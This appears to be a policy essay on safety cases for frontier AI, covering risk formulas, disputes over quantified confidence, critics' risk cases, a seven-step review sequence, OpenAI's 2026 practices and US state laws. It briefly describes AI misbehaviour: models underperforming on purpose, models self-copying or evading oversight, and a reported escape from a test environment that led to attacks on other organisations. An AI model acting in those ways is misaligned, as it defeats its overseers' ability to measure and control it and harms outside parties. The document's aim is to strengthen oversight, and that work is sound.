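R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the probability of success after time t and f(t) is the distribution of time invested. The developer calculates R for the safeguarded assistant and for a world without the assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

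One advantage is that the developer can update the estimate whenever the red team finds a new way in. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards suddenly stopped working altogether. The developer in the example allows itself one month to respond, so it would have had time. However, the three months depend on the example's settings, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the example a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say that some of its assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. One of these assumptions is that each attempt is independent. Correlation between attempts does not directly distort expected harm, which is a sum, but an attacker who shares a working jailbreak online changes p(t) for everyone.

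A claim that includes a numerical risk estimate still needs a separate estimate of confidence in the claim itself. The case still depends on claims that the red team is more competent than the average novice attacker and that the AI model behaves in tests as it does in use. Much of the support for the risk model's assumptions and parameters is just expert assessment. If reviewers are 80% confident in the case as a whole, they still have to account for the other 20%, for instance with the formula for expected risk. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest including randomness in the world in the argument and keeping doubts about the argument outside it.

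### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

Some engineers think none of these figures should influence a deployment decision. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods in a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and found that nine of them gave implausible results in some cases.

One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards. When the evidence on one of them became very weak, the score for the safety of the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence on the other hazards hid the problem. When they then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08. Another method gave 90.0% confidence in safety when assessors were 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86.4% when they were only 0.1%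 sure.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue, most recently in a March 2026 version of their report, that these counterexamples do not affect their method. Assessors judge soundness first, so they would already have rejected a hazard claim whose evidence had collapsed, or a list of hazards that nobody believed to be complete. The rules also multiply confidence in the hazard claims by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. If confidence in the hazard claims is 90%, overall confidence is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

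That deals with the incomplete list but only partly with hidden evidence, because a claim can be weak without being weak enough for assessors to reject it. For example, if twenty hazards are weighted equally, and assessors have 99% confidence in the claims about nineteen and 70% in the last, the partition rule gives more than 97%. But the probability that all twenty claims are true is at most 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and they expect assessors to notice and investigate it. This is reasonable, but it means the assessors are relying on the individual figures rather than the total.

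The reply about merging and splitting hazards is less convincing. A plain average of a 95% claim and a 50% claim is 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since arguments divide naturally and smaller claims would have less evidence behind them. Their own weights offer a better defence, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts together keep the weight of the original claim. But somebody has to justify those weights, which is difficult for frontier AI because developers cannot be sure they have listed all the hazards.

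Graydon and Holloway complain more broadly that nobody has shown that such methods give trustworthy results, and worked examples cannot show this. They want evidence that different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, and that different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores. They also want to know whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no experiments of this kind. It may never be possible to compare scores with catastrophes caused by frontier AI, because that would require enough catastrophes to make the comparison.

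The two sides disagree less about how to use the numbers. Graydon and Holloway object to relying on them to decide whether to deploy a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby treat them as a supplement to the logical checks, useful for comparing two arguments or deciding where more evidence would help most. These uses only require the figures to be roughly right relative to one another. But a developer who wants to claim that its risk is below 0.1% needs them to be right in absolute terms, and the reply to Graydon and Holloway gives no evidence that they are.

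## How reviewers and regulators should assess a complete case

A figure below the limit in a safety case is therefore not enough for a reviewer to approve a system. Clymer and colleagues recommend a wider process, with lower limits for worse harms, outside critics who argue against the developer, published guidelines, fixed rules where possible, and auditors who keep checking after approval and can revoke it.

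### Thresholds and rules

The thresholds are modeled on aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization uses a grid with five levels of probability and five of severity. The more severe an outcome is, the less likely it must be to be acceptable. Clymer and colleagues suggest that severity in a grid for AI could range from 10–100 deaths to the total disempowerment of humanity.

Suppose a regulator accepts a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which is one expected death. To keep expected deaths the same for an accident that kills a million people, it would have to set the limit at 0.0001%. Probably no safety case could support such a low figure. If the risk is 10% when the safety case is wrong, as in the earlier example, a reviewer needs at least 99% confidence in the case to meet the first limit and 99.999% to meet the second. For the worst outcomes, the developer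 would do better to reduce the 10% risk by adding safeguards that limit the damage even if the main argument fails.

A threshold also has to apply to a fixed period. A 0.1% risk every month adds up to about 1.2% over a year. Clymer and colleagues would require a new assessment before developers could extend a deployment, much as nuclear operators have to renew their certification. A regulator should also watch for developers that release a new model every few months and use the full risk allowance each time.

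Clymer and colleagues point to the British nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles as an example of guidelines for assessing safety cases. With such guidelines, developers would know in advance what evidence is sufficient, and outside experts could dispute the standard before a particular product depended on it. Some guidelines could then become hard standards, which are requirements that a system clearly meets or fails. In aviation, for example, a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability.

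Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, whereas regulators adopted safety cases so that each developer could argue from its own circumstances. The objection is strongest for AI, where a rule can be out of date within months. But Clymer and colleagues also say that each standard should be explicitly linked to the argument behind it. For example, a rule that lets a developer skip certain security measures because its models cannot copy themselves across the internet should lapse once one of them can. Fixed rules that expire in this way seem compatible with a flexible safety case.

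### Whether a risk case finds the missing hazards

The proposal to hear from critics responds to a failure in older industries. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that safety cases often leave out important hazards and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the fatal 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, raised a similar concern and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on what could go wrong.

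Clymer and colleagues would keep both the safety case and the risk case and put the AI system "on trial". Outside experts would write the risk case, the two sides would answer each other over several rounds, and the evaluators would decide based on both cases. They model the hearings on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, which meet largely in public and vote formally. Regulators would pay for competent red teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

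Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The rejection is a good reason to look at the Ministry's experience before copying the idea. However, a risk case might still be a useful addition to a safety case even if it is a poor substitute for one.

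A risk case clearly helps the evaluators, who no longer have to spot every gap themselves. But it helps with omitted hazards only if the critics think of hazards that the developer did not.

A reviewer can roughly estimate how many hazards both the developer and its critics have missed by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the developer lists 40 hazards. The critics, who have not seen that list, list 30, and 24 of these are also on the developer's list. The developer has found 80% of the critics' hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both.

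This estimate only works if the critics work independently of the developer. If both teams start from the same published threat models, 29 of the critics' 30 hazards might already be on the developer's list. The calculation then gives a total of about 41, the same number the two lists already contain, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that nothing is missing. Critics should write their list before they read the safety case, and at least some of them should come from outside the small community that writes the threat models.

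The critics who write a risk case also need access to the company's systems, because outsiders who have never seen its training infrastructure are unlikely to list the ways it could fail. Since their job is to find danger, they have a reason to pad the list with minor hazards, so the reviewer still has to judge how serious each one is. A risk case makes omissions less likely, but it does not guarantee that the list is complete.

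### A sequence for the reviewer

The following order for a review combines the proposals of Clymer and colleagues, who do not specify an order, with the methods from the earlier sections. Each step includes a finding that should stop approval.

1. Scope and threshold. The reviewer checks what the developer wants to do with the system, for whom and for how long, and which limit applies to each harm. Approval should stop if the system differs in any important way from the one the developer tested, or if the developer chose the limit after seeing the results.
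2. Completeness of hazards. The reviewer compares the developer's list with the critics'. A serious hazard that the safety case does not address should stop approval until the developer has dealt with it.
3. Soundness. The reviewer checks each step of the argument before looking at any probability. One essential step whose conclusion does not follow is enough to stop approval, however confident everyone is in the evidence.
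4. Defeaters. The reviewer reads the developer's reasons for dismissing objections and reopens a sample of them. Approval should stop if a defeater is still open, or if the developer accepted a doubt without estimating its risk.
5. Shared assumptions. For each hazard, the reviewer supposes that one argument has failed and considers whether the others would still be convincing. Approval should stop if one plausible failure, such as a model that underperforms on purpose, would defeat every argument at once and nobody has tested for it directly.
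6. Sensitivity of the total. The reviewer recalculates the overall risk with less favourable but reasonable inputs and combination rules. Approval should stop if the result crosses the limit.
7. Conditions for withdrawal. The safety case should state which findings would end the approval, who looks for them, who can withdraw the system and how quickly. Approval should stop if the only people with that power are those who would lose money by using it.

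The sixth step will often be decisive. The expected risk of about 0.6% in the earlier example assumed a 10% risk if the argument is wrong. If that risk is only 1%, the expected risk falls to about 0.15%. With a limit of 0.5%, the verdict depends entirely on the risk if the argument is wrong, which nobody can measure. A reviewer should not approve the system just because the lower guess would meet the limit.

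A good total cannot make up for a failure at an earlier step. The cyber case from the previous sections would stop at step three, because evidence of a fast response does not show that the AI cannot invent new attacks. The developer could repair this by claiming only that it would limit the damage. The case would then stop at step four, because the doubt about executives and the shutdown protocol is unresolved. More precise probabilities would not fix either problem.

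Step seven is harder for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot take the weights back, so the safety case has to hold for as long as people use the model, including after others have modified it.

Going through all seven steps for every update would take too long. A developer could instead show which claims a change affects, and reviewers could recheck those claims and everything that depends on them. This is easier if the case is divided into parts. Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have proposed components such as a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this breaks up a process whose stages affect one another. They give the example of new architectures that perform better but make a model's reasoning harder to read. A reviewer of the training stage might approve such a design as harmless,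 but months later it would undermine a safety case that relies on monitoring the model's reasoning. Review in parts therefore needs a rule that lets later reviewers reopen earlier approvals.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think the reverse may be true, because a more capable system needs a safer organisation around it. This seems right, since several of the steps above depend on people inside the company reporting bad news.

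### Safety cases or risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues for risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report gives the developer's own assessment of how large the risk is, whereas a risk case is an argument by critics that the system is unsafe. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

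A safety case could distort people's thinking because those writing it know from the start what conclusion they have to reach. A company that honestly estimates a 3% risk of catastrophe cannot write a successful safety case under a 0.1% limit, so it has a strong incentive to find a lower estimate. In a risk report, it could publish the 3% estimate and explain it.

Feakins and colleagues share some of this concern. Assurance engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues argue that this is a failure of practice, and that engineers who do the job properly gather evidence about risks throughout development, as Greenblatt wants. But they do not show that a company under commercial pressure will do this. The failure of the Nimrod safety case is a reason for doubt, because British military aviation had far more experience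 with safety cases than any AI developer has.

The choice may matter less than the debate suggests, because a risk report also needs an argument for its number. Without one, a reviewer has nothing to check at steps three to five. A developer could publish its estimate with the argument behind it, and accept that the estimate will sometimes be above the limit.

### What developers do now

OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration in September 2026, but its guidelines for training already include several parts of the process above. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), by the Chinese business journalist 卜, summarises them. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review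 the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

The vetoes are a real change because one senior leader can now stop a run alone, although everyone with a veto is still an executive. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, company leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions.

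The dissent report is a risk case written by an insider, who knows things that outside critics do not but also depends on the company for a salary. Events at OpenAI suggest that this matters. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times, reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations. It reports that executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The warnings came before the new guidelines, so they are not evidence that the guidelines fail.

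A later dispute is more worrying for the dissent report. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff. Wang had co-led the safety case programme. They write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the letter gives only one side. But if staff are as afraid as it describes, those who write dissent reports will be careful about what they put in them.

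Another question is who decides whether a system has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, several experts told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that the attack appeared to put OpenAI's models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. It announced its first Critical model, Astra, more than five weeks later. The experts may have been wrong about the earlier models, but no outside body had the authority to decide.

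In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and introduced a review before each move to the next stage. Although OpenAI still conducts these reviews itself, they fit the principle that a safety case covers one setting only. The staged approach also gives proper attention to internal use, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* treated as a secondary application in 2024.

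Outside review has started on a small scale. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but says that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The level of access matters because a reviewer who sees only what the company provides can check whether its argument is sound, but is poorly placed to find hazards that the argument leaves out.

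### What the law requires

American states have moved faster than Congress.

| Law | Timing | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
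| SB 813 (California) | Signed 9 September 2026 | Criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI |
| AB 1405 (California) | Signed 9 September 2026 | A registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, gives the dates and reporting deadlines for the first three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the date of the Illinois audits. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties, and every year a state department will recommend updates to the law (California Governor's Office, 2025).

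None of these laws appears to require a complete safety case or an overall risk figure. The frameworks that developers must publish mostly describe procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, describes how OpenAI assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. A reviewer could learn from it how the company intends to work, but could not use it to take a particular release through the seven steps.

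The two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who assess AI safety. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. McNerney's office confirms the signing of SB 813, which the senator wrote, and calls it the first framework of its kind in the nation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, explains why OpenAI supports both bills. AB 1405 sets requirements for auditors' independence, transparency and accountability. OpenAI would prefer federal rules, so that assessors everywhere meet the same standards on qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

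Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed its own procedure for judging risk without assessing whether the judgement was right. The audit would still be useful because an auditor checking the records might discover that the developer skipped a review or ignored a warning.

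The laws also leave out the last part of the process that Clymer and colleagues proposed, in which a regulator can revoke its approval. Developers don't need approval under these laws, so enforcement mostly means penalties after a violation. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
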